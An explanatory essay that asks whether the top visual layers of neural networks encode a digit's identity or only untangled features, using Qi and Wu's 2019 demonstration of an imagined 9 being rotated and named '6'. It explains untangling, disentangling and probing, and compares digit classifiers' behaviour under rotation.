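# Do the visual layers of a vision-language network encode what an object is, or only its untangled features?

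## What it means for a layer to encode what an object is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images as well as text and answers in text. If it is given a picture of a handwritten digit and asked which digit it is, it answers with a word, such as "six". Dozens of layers lie between the pixels and that word. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and together they turn numbers that describe strokes on a background into numbers from which the model can name a category. Machine-learning researchers ask where that change happens and whether it happens in any single place, and neuroscientists have long studied the same problem in the brain.

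Qi and Wu (2019), in *Human-like machine thinking*, had a small network imagine a 9, turn it upside down and name the result. The network named it 6, and they concluded that its top visual layer encodes "untangled features" of the image and not the digit's identity. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how we define "encode" and "untangled", which both have more than one meaning in the literature.

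### From image to word

*Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2026) describes the three main parts of most current models: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, with patches $p$ pixels wide, yields $(H/p)(W/p)$ vectors. LLaVA 1.5, an open model common in studies of this kind, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and produces 576 vectors, a grid of 24 by 24. Google's Gemma 3 starts from a larger image, pools neighbouring patches and ends up with 256. The connector, often a network of only two layers, then converts the vectors to the size that the language model accepts, and these converted vectors are called visual tokens.

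The language model then handles the patch vectors much as it handles text. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they take their place in the context like the vector for any word. Layer by layer, the model moves information between positions, so that the position where the answer has to appear can draw on both the image and the question. The output head then turns the final vector at that position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and if "six" scores highest, the model answers "six". The output head is one example of a readout, meaning any downstream part that turns a representation into an answer.

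The connector, the obvious place to divide vision from language, is only an approximate boundary. CLIP and SigLIP, the encoders in LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3, learned by matching whole images to their captions, so words shaped their representations before they were connected to a language model. In Qwen3-VL, Qwen (2025) take features from three levels of the vision encoder and add them to the first three layers of the language model, so mid-level features can reach it without passing through the encoder's top layer. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines networks with no separate vision encoder, which feed pixel patches straight to the language model and so have no obvious top visual layer.

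A visual token comes from one image patch but does not always describe that patch. Đukić and colleagues found that caption-trained encoders use some patch positions to store information about the whole image. The category of a dog may therefore be present in tokens from patches far from the dog.

### Manifolds and untangling

A layer represents an image as a list of activations, one for each unit. If the layer has 1,000 units, these activations are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Shifting, enlarging or tilting a 6 in the image moves the point. All the points that such changes can produce form a surface called the object's manifold. When only tilt and size vary, the surface is two-dimensional, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. The manifold of the whole class "the digit 6" is larger because it also includes differences in handwriting.

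DiCarlo and Cox (2007) used this picture in *Untangling invariant object recognition* to explain why recognition is hard. Their example is a world with two faces, Joe and Sam. The retina sends its signals onward through about a million cells, so each glimpse of Joe is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. Joe's manifold and Sam's do not cross in that space, but they are folded into each other like two sheets of paper in one crumpled ball. The signals contain everything needed to tell the two men apart, but in a format where no flat cut through the space separates all of Joe's points from all of Sam's.

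Untangling is the process that makes a flat cut possible. A flat cut amounts to a weighted sum with a threshold, so the condition is easy to write down. Let $r(x)$ be the layer's representation of image $x$. The layer has untangled the digit 6 if there are weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w \cdot r(x) + b > 0$$

for every image of a 6, and the same sum is below zero for every image of another digit. (In practice researchers settle for most images.) DiCarlo and Cox chose this standard because a single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. A unit in an artificial network does much the same.

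They also had evidence that the brain produces such a format. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for object recognition, even when the object's position and size varied. More powerful classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, so the success was due to the format of the inferotemporal activity rather than the power of the classifier.

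In this original sense, a layer's manifolds are untangled when a simple readout can recover the object's identity from them. Saying that a layer holds untangled features but does not encode identity is therefore close to a contradiction, unless "untangled" refers to another property, such as position, or "encode" means more than being available to a simple readout.

### Collapsing, flattening and turning

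A layer can separate object manifolds in two ways. It might collapse each manifold to a point, so that every view of Joe produces identical activity, or it might flatten the manifolds into separate sheets that lie side by side, so that one weighted sum of the activity gives the identity and another gives the pose. DiCarlo and Cox favoured flattening because it keeps information that an animal needs for other purposes. It also fits inferotemporal neurons better, since these respond to objects only within a limited part of the visual field.

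Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, supply exact terms for the difference. Write $\phi$ for the function that turns an image into a representation and $g$ for a change to the image, such as a rotation. The representation is equivariant to $g$ if there is a map $M_g$ with

$$\phi(g x) \approx M_g\, \phi(x)$$

for all images $x$. In words, rotating the image changes the representation in a regular way that one can predict without looking at the image again. Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ does nothing: rotate the image and the representation stays put. Lenc and Vedaldi add that $M_g$ should be simple, for instance linear, and there is a good reason for this. If a representation loses no information at all, some $M_g$ always exists, because one can reconstruct the image, rotate it and run the layer again.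 Without the demand for simplicity, even an encrypted copy of the image would count as equivariant, since one could decrypt it, rotate the image and encrypt the result with the same key.

Invariance to rotation is mostly useful for recognising apples, because an apple on its side is still an apple, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) tests networks on this by rotating a picture of a 6. The correct label remains "six" for rotations of up to 90 degrees either way and becomes "nine" beyond that. A layer that is invariant to all rotations maps the "six" and "nine" versions to the same point, so no readout can then separate them.

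Some networks have this property built in. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. These autoencoders split each input into a part that rotation leaves unchanged and a separate estimate of pose. Given a 6 and the same 6 turned upside down, which looks like a 9, such a network would have to represent the difference entirely in the pose. Identifying the digit would therefore require both parts.

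### Disentangling is something else

"Disentangled" and "untangled" mean different things, though authors do not always distinguish them. The best-known formal definition of "disentangled" comes from Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They imagine a grid on which an object can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour without becoming a different object. A representation of that world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, one per kind of change, so that recolouring the object moves its representation only within the colour subspace. They call it a "linear disentangled representation" if the movements within each subspace are also linear.

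*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that no definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. Some researchers want each unit to carry one factor. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the factors only need to lie along directions at right angles to each other, and that single units are not special.

A layer with two units is enough to show how untangling can succeed where disentangling, on either of these last two views, fails. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a 6 and $-1$ for a 9, and let $p$ be the digit's horizontal position. Suppose the activations are

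$$a = s + p, \qquad b = p.$$

The weighted sum $a - b$ gives $s$ exactly, so identity is perfectly untangled. But unit $a$ mixes identity with position, and the directions in which changes of identity and changes of position move the point are 45 degrees apart, not 90. Disentangling in the linear sense is therefore a stronger condition than untangling.

The difference affects how accurately a classifier can read the encoded information. In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) simulated two variables and tilted their directions towards each other while keeping both linearly separable. Classifiers that had to learn from a few noisy examples became less accurate. They then altered recordings from monkeys' visual cortex in a similar way, rotating the average responses to the object classes into the directions in which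 responses already varied within a class. This left the degree of invariance unchanged, but the object's class could be read much less accurately.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a layer encodes identity may be making any of these claims:

- Identity is readable there. A weighted sum of the activations comes out high for 6s and low for all other digits.
- Identity is stable there. Move a 6 to the left or tilt it by ten degrees, and whatever marks it as a 6 in that layer stays the same.
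- The layer groups images by category and not by likeness. A 4 with a closed top lies nearer to an open-topped 4 than to the 9 it resembles.
- Later layers use it. Change the part of the representation that separates 6s from 9s, and the model's answer changes from "six" to "nine".

Readability is the easiest of these to establish. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable from a frozen network's representation. The result always depends on how powerful the classifier is. Joe and Sam are distinguishable even on the retina if the decoder is complicated enough. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a comparison with an encrypted file, which one might say represents its contents only for those who hold the key. The paper explains that researchers prefer linear probes as a proxy for what the next layer or brain area could extract, but warns that the proxy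 is rough, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions.

Stability alone is very weak evidence that a layer encodes what an object is. A layer that produced the same activations for every image would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about the images. An object's identity can also be readable when the activations change. With flattened manifolds, the activations shift whenever the digit moves, but the weighted sum that picks out 6s stays the same.

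A linear classifier can also read category from a layer that does not group objects by category. In *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024) showed patients 54 pictures, one for each combination of six categories and nine shapes, while recording from electrode arrays in an object-sensitive region of the brain. An owl and a bunch of grapes, for instance, had the same overall shape. On all four arrays, pictures with similar shapes produced similar neural responses, but the similarity of the responses had no significant relation to category. A linear classifier could still identify the category from the responses on every array.

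In *Visualizing and Understanding Vision System*, Qi and Jiang (2020) trained a digit encoder without labels. From the 32 units in its top layer, a simple classifier could identify the digit 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But a two-dimensional map of the representations was organized mainly by the digit's position in the image, with identities intertwined and clustered only locally. Whether this layer "encodes identity" therefore depends on whether the phrase means that a classifier can recover identity from the activations or that identity is the main way the representations are organized.

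Neuroscientists have worried for some time that information may be readable from a brain region without being used by the brain. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), successful decoding shows that information is present, but calling it a representation also claims that other regions read it out. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) similarly distinguishes responses that are sensitive to a feature from functional responses, which make the feature available to other processes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised what they saw.

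Researchers have to change a network's representations to find out whether it uses a piece of information. In activation patching, they replace part of the representation in one run with the same part from another run and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to a representation and check whether the answer moves towards a chosen concept. In ablation, they delete or overwrite part of a representation and check which abilities the network loses.

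These methods can also mislead, because changing a layer can change the model's answer even if the layer doesn't encode categories. For example, pixels don't encode digits as categories, but replacing the pixels of a 6 with those of a 9 will make the model answer "nine", because later layers identify the digit from the new strokes. An intervention at a higher layer can be explained the same way unless it changes the category while leaving the visible shape alone. This is unusually hard to do with a 6 and a 9, which have the same shape and differ only in orientation.

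## The 2019 demonstration: an imagined 9 is turned upside down and named 6

Qi and Wu, both then at the University of Oxford, called their network Language Guided Imagination (LGI). They wanted a machine that thinks roughly as they believed people do. For example, someone who sees heavy rain imagines holding an umbrella and staying dry, and that scene leads to the next thought. They argued that a language model only estimates which word is likely to come next and has no scene to go with the words. In LGI, a verbal command would change an inner picture, which would then produce words. *Oxford researchers develop AI machine to think like humans* (2019), an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes Qi's hope that the work "may open a new page of AI".

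The network is much smaller than LLaVA or Gemma. It handles single digits and commands of a few words, and it has no image patches, visual tokens or pretrained language model.

### The parts of the network

The vision part is an autoencoder. Its encoder has four layers, V1 to V4, and every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Most image networks of the time were convolutional and slid the same small filters across the whole picture. Qi and Wu rejected that design, arguing that nothing in an animal's visual system scans the retina this way. They call the top layer AIT, after the anterior inferior temporal lobe, and treat it as the network's most abstract description of an image. In anatomy, V4 and the anterior inferior temporal cortex are different areas, but in LGI both names refer to the same layer. A decoder turns a vector back into a picture. The autoencoder learns by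 comparing the picture it produces with the one it received, so it needs no digit names.

On the language side, a "binarizer" converts each typed symbol into a vector of zeros and ones, $L_0$. A second module extracts quantities. Given "move left 12", it should output the number 12 once the last symbol has arrived. Qi and Wu named this module IPS, after the intraparietal sulcus, a brain region that processes number. The module is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that takes in a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its output is $L_1$. A "textizer" converts an output vector back to text by rounding its numbers and looking up the symbol with that code. It returns a single symbol, whereas most networks use a softmax here, which gives every possible answer a probability.

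The module that joins vision to language is the PFC, named after the prefrontal cortex. It consists of another LSTM and a fully connected layer. At each time step $t$ it receives

$$c(t) = [L_0(t),\, L_1(t),\, V_3(t),\, V_4(t)]$$

and outputs

$$a'(t) = [L_0'(t),\, V_3'(t)],$$

where the primes mark predictions. $L_0'$ is the predicted next symbol, and $V_3'$ is a prediction of what the third visual layer will contain at the next step. So the PFC reads two visual layers, V3 and AIT, but predicts only V3. It never outputs an AIT vector.

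Qi and Wu trained the PFC to predict the next frame of a sequence, a frame being one symbol together with one image. If $a(t+1) = [L_0(t+1),\, V_3(t+1)]$ is what really comes next and the sequence has $T$ steps, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert a'(t) - a(t+1) \rVert^2 .$$

The loss is the squared distance between prediction and reality, averaged over the sequence. If the input is a picture of a digit with the command "move left 12", the correct prediction is the next symbol and an unchanged digit until the last symbol arrives, and then the same digit 12 pixels further left. Manipulating an image on command and describing one on request are therefore the same kind of task for the PFC, and one loss covers both. Qi and Wu call this essentially unsupervised learning, but that is a stretch for naming, since the training sequence includes the correct name as the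 next symbol to predict.

They trained the vision and language parts first, separately, and then the PFC, by analogy with human development, in which sight and hearing mature well before the prefrontal cortex. AIT had therefore taken its final form before any digit's name entered the training, so anything it contains about a digit's class was learned from pictures alone.

### Eight commands

The PFC learned eight forms of command, which Qi and Wu call syntaxes. They added them in stages to the same network.

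| Command | What the network learned to do | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| "move left x", "move right x" (two forms) | shift the digit by x pixels, with x from 0 to 28 | 50,000 |
| "this is ..." | complete the sentence with the digit's name | 50,000 |
| "the size is ..." | add "big" or "small" | 1,000 |
| "the size is not ..." | add the opposite word | 200 |
| "give me a ..." | produce a picture of the digit named | 5,000 |
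| "enlarge", "shrink" | change the digit's size | no separate figure |
| "rotate ..." | turn the digit by a given angle | no separate figure |

The results for the "move" commands are the most detailed. The PFC placed the shifted digit correctly whether the command was 11 or 12 symbols long, and when a command pushed the digit partly off the screen, the network drew the part that remained. After receiving "m", it also predicted the rest of "move", the only command it had learned at that stage. For the second word, it first predicted "right", then switched to "left" when it received the letter "l".

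With the same training settings, the network took 1,000 steps to learn the plain sentence about size and then 200 to learn "not". Qi and Wu were struck by this speed and compare it to a child building on what it already knows. They do not describe a network trained on the sentence with "not" from the start, which would have been the natural comparison.

Of the eight commands, "this is ..." is the one relevant to object identity. The network named digits correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, the only accuracy figure that Qi and Wu give for any of the commands. That is low compared with dedicated digit classifiers, which had long since passed 99 per cent on centred handwritten digits, but LGI had to produce the name through a module that also moved, resized and rotated things.

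### From "give me a 9" to "6"

The demonstration chains several of these commands together. Qi and Wu say that the network first "closed its eyes", by which they mean that no picture entered the encoder from outside. Every image after that point was the network's own product. The sequence then ran as follows:

1. The command "give me a 9" led the PFC to output a vector $V_3'$, from which the decoder drew a 9.
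2. After "rotate 180", the PFC output a new vector, and the decoder drew the 9 upside down.
3. After "this is", the PFC predicted the symbol "6".
4. After "enlarge", the digit became bigger.
5. Asked about the size, the network answered "big".

Qi and Wu note that "give me a ..." produces something like an average of all the training examples of a digit, so the 9 in the first step was not a particular person's handwriting. A typical 9 turned upside down probably makes a fairly typical 6, which may be easier to name than many of the digits the 72.7 per cent figure is based on.

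The third step is the one that bears on what the layers encode. The network created the digit from the word "9" and never received the word "6". During the rotation, the PFC had to predict a visual vector, not a name. The network produced the new name only in response to the next command, and that name matched the rotated image rather than the original word.

The PFC is also a recurrent network, so it can carry information from one step to the next. Qi and Wu do not say whether they cleared its memory between commands. If they did not, its memory could still have held the "9" from the first command and the instruction to rotate by 180 degrees, in some form, when the network answered "6".

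### The full loop and the short cut

Qi and Wu ran the sequence in two ways. In the full loop, the decoder turns $V_3'$ into a picture, and that picture enters the encoder at the bottom, just as a picture from outside would. Write $d$ for the decoder, $e_3$ for the part of the encoder that leads from a picture to V3, and $e_4$ for the last step, from V3 to AIT. At the next time step the PFC then receives

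$$V_3 = e_3\big(d(V_3')\big), \qquad V_4 = e_4(V_3).$$

The network draws the upside-down 9 and then takes the drawing as input, so its visual layers are processing a picture of a 6 when it names the digit.

The short cut skips the drawing. The vector $V_3'$ goes straight to AIT:

$$V_4 = e_4(V_3').$$

The PFC also takes a V3 vector as input, and this is presumably $V_3'$, though Qi and Wu mention only the route to AIT. This version involves no picture and does not use the two lowest visual layers. Qi and Wu consider it the more lifelike of the two. They argue that people thinking about an umbrella usually form something vague and fast rather than a complete image, and the short cut is meant to imitate that.

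The network also called the rotated 9 a 6 in the short cut, so its answer in the full loop did not depend on drawing a new 6 and passing it through the whole encoder. The vector that the PFC predicted after "rotate 180", together with whatever AIT computed from it, was enough for the PFC to answer "6".

### What Qi and Wu concluded

Based on the short cut, the 2019 study suggests that AIT, the top visual layer, holds untangled features of a seen or imagined picture but does not encode which digit the picture shows. The paper gives this conclusion only half a sentence.

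The paper does not spell out the steps in between, but the argument is probably as follows. Rotating an object ordinarily changes its orientation, not what it is. If AIT had stored the category "nine", the category should therefore have survived the half turn, and the network should have output "9". It output "6", so AIT must have passed on a description of strokes and their positions, which the PFC matched to a digit only when the command "this is" called for it. It is doubtful that this follows, since a layer that did sort images by category could also have classed the turned digit as a 6.

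It is unclear which sense of "encode" Qi and Wu meant. They write of "untangled" features here, but in the abstract they write that the encoder's job is to "disentangle" images, and they seem to use the two words interchangeably. Their contrast makes little sense if "untangled" is used as DiCarlo and Cox used it, so Qi and Wu may have meant that AIT has no explicit label, that is, no unit or pattern that stands for "six" whatever the 6 looks like.

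The 2019 paper does not say which part of a brain would represent identity instead, but Qi and Jiang proposed a candidate a year later in *Visualizing and Understanding Vision System*, where they studied a similar autoencoder by itself. The units in its top layer responded to features in particular regions of the image rather than to particular digits, and they suggested that higher modules "such as the middle temporal gyri" may represent identity. The middle temporal gyrus lies outside the visual cortex proper, between areas that process objects and areas that process language. Together, the two papers claim that the top of the visual system encodes features and that areas beyond it encode categories.

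### The 2020 successor

In *Human-like general language processing*, Qi and Jiang (2020) built this division into a larger network, HGLP. Its visual encoder is still an autoencoder trained without labels, with layers V1 to V4, and it condenses each image into a vector of 32 bytes. The language side now works with sound. A second autoencoder turns a spoken sentence into another 32-byte vector and can pronounce a sentence from such a vector. Several modules named after brain regions sit between these two autoencoders and an executive module at the top, called dlPFC (for dorsolateral prefrontal cortex). One of them, Wernicke, splits sentences into words, and another, Broca, assembles sentences.

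The module that names digits is called MTG, after the middle temporal gyrus. It is an LSTM that translates between visual vectors and words, and Qi and Jiang trained it with supervision, on inputs paired with the outputs they wanted. When the network received an image of a 3 and the phrase "it is ?", MTG output the word "three", Broca combined it with "it is", and the executive module produced no output. In the other direction, MTG turns the word "six" into a visual vector from which the decoder can draw a 6.

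Qi and Jiang then repeated the demonstration with the digits swapped, again cutting off all outside images. At the word "six", MTG produced a vector and the decoder drew a 6. The drawing went back into the visual encoder, and at the word "rotate" MTG converted the vector for a 6 into the vector for a 9. The network drew and encoded the 9, then answered "nine" to "it is ?". After "shrink", the imagined 9 became smaller. The network drew each picture and passed it back through the visual encoder. Qi and Jiang do not describe a short cut in HGLP that skips these steps, so their version lacks the condition that led to the 2019 conclusion.

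It does show that the renaming also works from 6 to 9, and in a second network. But it is weak evidence that identity is found in the middle temporal gyrus (MTG) and not in the visual layers, because Qi and Jiang chose the location when they connected the names to MTG and trained it to produce them. Qi and Wu had earlier given that job to the PFC. In both networks, the module that names the digit also rotates it, so neither has a separate place for categories that takes no part in handling the image.

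The visual vector in HGLP represents an object's position in space as well as its features. The brain is often said to process what an object is and where it is along two separate pathways, but Qi and Jiang left this separation out for simplicity.

### Missing figures and tests

Neither paper gives a success rate for rotation. Qi and Wu illustrate one 9 that becomes a 6, and Qi and Jiang one 6 that becomes a 9. It is unknown whether there were other attempts, or how many failed. Naming accuracy was 72.7 per cent, so more than one answer in four was wrong. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong names, each would come up about 3 per cent of the time, and a "6" by luck would be unlikely. But mistakes with digits are rarely spread evenly, and Qi and Wu do not report which digits the network confused. If it often mixed up 6 and 9 in ordinary pictures, the answer after the rotation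 would be much weaker evidence.

A success rate would be useful because imagined rotation has proved hard for much larger models. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open vision-language models on short strings of characters that can also be read upside down. Six of the models read both the upright and the turned strings correctly more than 93 per cent of the time. The best of the nine was right in 6.14 per cent of cases when it was shown only the upright string and asked what it would read after a half turn. LGI was trained specifically on a "rotate" command, which probably made its task easier.

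The simplest control would have been to ask for the digit's name before rotating it. If the short cut had given "9" before the turn and "6" after it, the turn would clearly have caused the change of name. In the published sequence, the network names the digit only once, after the rotation. Testing other digits would also have helped. An 8 or a 0 should keep its name after a half turn, while a 4 becomes a shape that is not a digit. If the network still called that shape "4", its naming would tolerate rotation for at least some digits, and the idea that names follow the strokes would be too general to explain the change from 9 to 6.

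Qi and Wu also did not isolate AIT's contribution. The PFC receives V3 as well, so it could in principle have named the digit from V3 and made little use of AIT. Blanking the AIT input while leaving V3 in place would have tested this. Qi and Jiang ran a similar test in 2020, but on speech. HGLP still produced readable sentences with one of Broca's 32 units silenced, but its speech broke down quickly as they silenced more. With all 32 silenced, it produced only "u7 3", which they compare to the speech of patients with damage to the real Broca's area. They report no such lesions to the visual vector or to MTG during the rotation task.

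Qi and Wu also did not train a probe on AIT, although that would have been the most direct way to test whether digit identity can be read from it. A year later, Qi and Jiang trained a probe on the similar autoencoder in *Visualizing and Understanding Vision System*, but not on LGI itself.

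## Why the renamed digit does not settle the question

Qi and Wu took the answer "6" as a sign that AIT does not encode the digit's identity. This follows only if identity means a label that the digit gets when the network creates it and keeps no matter how the picture changes.

### Three hypotheses and one answer

There are at least three things that AIT might carry:

- A persistent label. AIT carries the category "nine" from the moment the network imagines a 9, and rotation leaves that category alone.
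- A current label. AIT carries the category of whatever the picture shows now, so the label changes from "nine" to "six" when the shape does.
- Shape features. AIT describes the strokes, such as where the loop is, and the PFC draws the line between 6s and 9s when it has to produce a name.

A persistent label predicts the answer "9". A current label predicts "6", and so do shape features. The network's answer therefore counts against the persistent label but does not help us choose between the other two. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

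$$\frac{P(\text{current label}\mid \text{"6"})}{P(\text{shape features}\mid \text{"6"})} = \frac{P(\text{"6"}\mid \text{current label})}{P(\text{"6"}\mid \text{shape features})}\times\frac{P(\text{current label})}{P(\text{shape features})}$$

"6" is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Qi and Wu concluded in favour of shape features, but someone who thought a current label equally likely before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

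The persistent label was also a weak candidate from the start. AIT has no memory of its own, and its activity depends only on the V3 vector it receives at that moment. A label could survive the half turn if the predicted V3 vector retained some trace of the digit's origin, or if the encoder recognised an upside-down 9 as a 9 from details of the shape that rotation preserves. Some digit classifiers can do the latter. But AIT learned from pictures without names, and nothing in particular about that training would lead it to treat a 9 and an upside-down 9 as the same thing.

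### A layer with two numbers

Suppose that a layer has only two units. The first, $a$, is $+1$ if the digit's loop is at the top and $-1$ if it is at the bottom. The second, $b$, gives the stroke width, here 0.3. A half turn moves the loop and leaves the stroke width alone:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-a, b).$$

An upright 9 is then $(1, 0.3)$, and the same 9 upside down is $(-1, 0.3)$. The two label hypotheses require a third unit, $c$, which is $+1$ for "nine" and $-1$ for "six". If the label is persistent, the network sets $c$ when it creates the digit, and the half turn does not change $c$. If the label is current, $c$ always has the same sign as $a$. The readout outputs "9" if the number it uses is positive and "6" if it is negative.

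| Hypothesis | Layer before the half turn | Layer after the half turn | Number the readout uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent label | (1, 0.3, 1) | (−1, 0.3, 1) | c = 1 | "9" |
| Current label | (1, 0.3, 1) | (−1, 0.3, −1) | c = −1 | "6" |
| Shape features | (1, 0.3) | (−1, 0.3) | a = −1 | "6" |

The layer with shape features has no unit for the digit's name, but the name is easy to read from it. With the weights $w = (1, 0)$, the weighted sum $w \cdot r$ equals $a$, which is positive for every 9 and negative for every 6, so a linear probe would score 100 per cent. By DiCarlo and Cox's standard, this layer has untangled the two digits completely. The image feature "loop at the top" is also the direction that separates 9s from 6s.

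A current label differs from shape features only when $a$ can take values between $-1$ and $+1$, as it might for a badly written digit whose loop sits near the middle. If $a$ is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, $c$ is just a copy of it. Suppose a clear 9 has $a = 1$, a doubtful 9 has $a = 0.2$ and a doubtful 6 has $a = -0.2$. Measured by $a$, the doubtful 9 is 0.8 away from the clear 9 but only 0.4 away from the doubtful 6. Measured by $c$, the two 9s are in the same place and the 6 is 2 away. The weighted sum classifies all three digits correctly in both layers, but only the unit $c$ groups them by category rather than by likeness. To choose between the two hypotheses, we therefore also need to test which way a layer groups digits, and turning a clear 9 into a clear 6 doesn't test that.

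A direction that separates upright 6s from 9s is also very easy to find. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*, Lee, Hwang and Shin (2020) trained linear classifiers on the raw pixels of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and the error for upright 6s against upright 9s was 0.2 per cent. If being readable by a weighted sum were enough for encoding, the raw pixels would already encode whether the image shows a 6 or a 9.

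### What the naming module receives

So far the persistent label has looked like the one hypothesis that the demonstration rules out. Even that is not certain, because the PFC receives V3 as well as AIT. Let $s_4$ be the evidence from AIT and $s_3$ the evidence from V3, with positive values favouring "9", and suppose that the PFC combines them as

$$s = \alpha s_4 + \beta s_3 .$$

If AIT held a persistent "nine", $s_4$ would be $+1$ after the half turn, while V3's description of the turned strokes would make $s_3 = -1$. The sum would then be $\alpha - \beta$, and the network would output "6" whenever it gave V3 more weight than AIT. Qi and Wu did not measure these weights.

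Another complication comes from how the PFC learned to rotate. Its target for a half turn was the V3 vector of a real picture of the digit upside down. Call this vector $V_3^{*}$, and suppose that AIT responds smoothly, so that a small change in V3 produces a change in AIT at most $K$ times as large. Then

$$\lVert e_4(V_3') - e_4(V_3^{*}) \rVert \le K\, \lVert V_3' - V_3^{*} \rVert .$$

If the training worked, the right-hand side is small, and AIT's activity in the short cut is almost the same as if the encoder had received a picture of an upside-down 9. The short cut therefore adds little to the full loop, even though Qi and Wu based their conclusion on it. Both come close to showing the network an upside-down 9 and having it name the digit. The network learned to name digits before it learned to rotate them, so it probably learned the names from upright digits, and the closest match to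 an upside-down 9 among those is a 6.

### Why 6 and 9 are an unusual pair

For most objects, a persistent label and a current label would agree. A dog that rolls onto its back is still a dog, so the answer "dog" doesn't show whether the network kept the old label or worked out a new one. The two labels differ when a 9 is turned upside down, which is presumably why the demonstration looks so informative. But they differ only because the half turn changes the right answer, so a network that still answered "9" would be making a mistake. We would therefore expect any competent digit reader to answer "6", however its layers store the information.

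There are a few other pairs like this. Lee and colleagues mention birds and bats, since bats usually hang upside down. In their pixel experiment, they rotated the 6s and 9s by quarter turns but kept the original labels, so the linear classifier had to ignore orientation. Its error rose from 0.2 to 13 per cent, though rotated 1s and 9s remained separable. When they gave each combination of digit and rotation its own label, the error for 6s and 9s fell to 1.1 per cent, but their method makes the rotation available to the classifier, which would make the task much easier.

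### How digit classifiers name a turned 6 or 9

Ordinary digit classifiers behave much like LGI. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, trained a convolutional network on upright MNIST digits and then tested it with digits at every angle. In their examples, the network labeled a 6 turned by 170 degrees a "9", and a 9 turned by 170 degrees a "6". It was a standard classifier with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it had no imagination component or separate module for naming.

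*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports how often a network renames an upside-down digit. A plain convolutional network that had learned every digit label except "6" called 67 per cent of upside-down 6s "9". When the missing label was "9" instead, the network called 82 per cent of upside-down 9s "6". These figures probably overstate how often a normal classifier would rename the digits, because each network lacked the digit's original label. The rates also vary with the handwriting, and were about 8 and 74 per cent on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits.

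The same experiments included networks that had to learn the missing digit from a rule. For the 6 the rule is that if the upside-down image is a 9, the original must be a 6:

$$\text{name}(\text{rotated } x) = 9 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{name}(x) = 6 .$$

The task goes back to *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024), which found that many methods satisfy the rule without learning what a 6 looks like. The network stops labelling the rotated image as a 9, so the rule's condition never applies. Takemura and Inoue found the same. One method never labelled an upside-down 6 as a 9, and it recognised none of the upright 6s.

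The DeepStochLog method did learn the missing digits. Trained without labels for 6, it classified 98 per cent of upright 6s correctly and 65 per cent of upside-down 6s as 9s. Trained without labels for 9, it classified 96 per cent of upright 9s correctly but only 1 per cent of upside-down 9s as 6s. So two networks can classify upright digits about equally well and still classify upside-down digits very differently. Whether a network renames a turned digit seems to depend a good deal on the details of its training, so it would be rash to infer from one renamed 9 how a particular layer stores categories.

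### Encoders that ignore rotation

If a network's top layer were completely invariant to rotation, the network could not rename a 6 as a 9 when the digit was turned. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* includes a task in which a 6 turned far enough counts as a 9. Networks built to treat all rotations alike scored 50 per cent on it, which is chance, while networks that could learn how much rotation to ignore scored 100 per cent.

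In the networks built for full equivariance, the failure came from the pooling step at the end. The internal layers still change in a regular way when the digit turns, but the pooling step combines the responses to all orientations and discards the differences between them. Replacing that step with a small trainable network, or making the last convolutional layer an ordinary one, made the task solvable without changes to the earlier layers. Here the features contain what is needed to tell a 6 from a 9, and the last steps determine whether the network can label them correctly.

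Encoders that learn invariance without labels have the same problem. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations*, Kwon, Choi and Ryu (2023) trained an encoder to split an image into an estimate of its rotation, an estimate of its position and a vector for everything else. They then sorted randomly rotated digits into ten groups using only that vector. The groups matched the true digits 90.4 per cent of the time, with many 6s and 9s in the wrong group. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when they removed the 9s from the data. *Equivariant Wavelets* (2021) uses fixed filters instead of learned ones, and the version of its method that is insensitive to direction also confuses 6 and 9, more often than any other pair. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) avoids the problem by leaving 9 out of its rotated digits.

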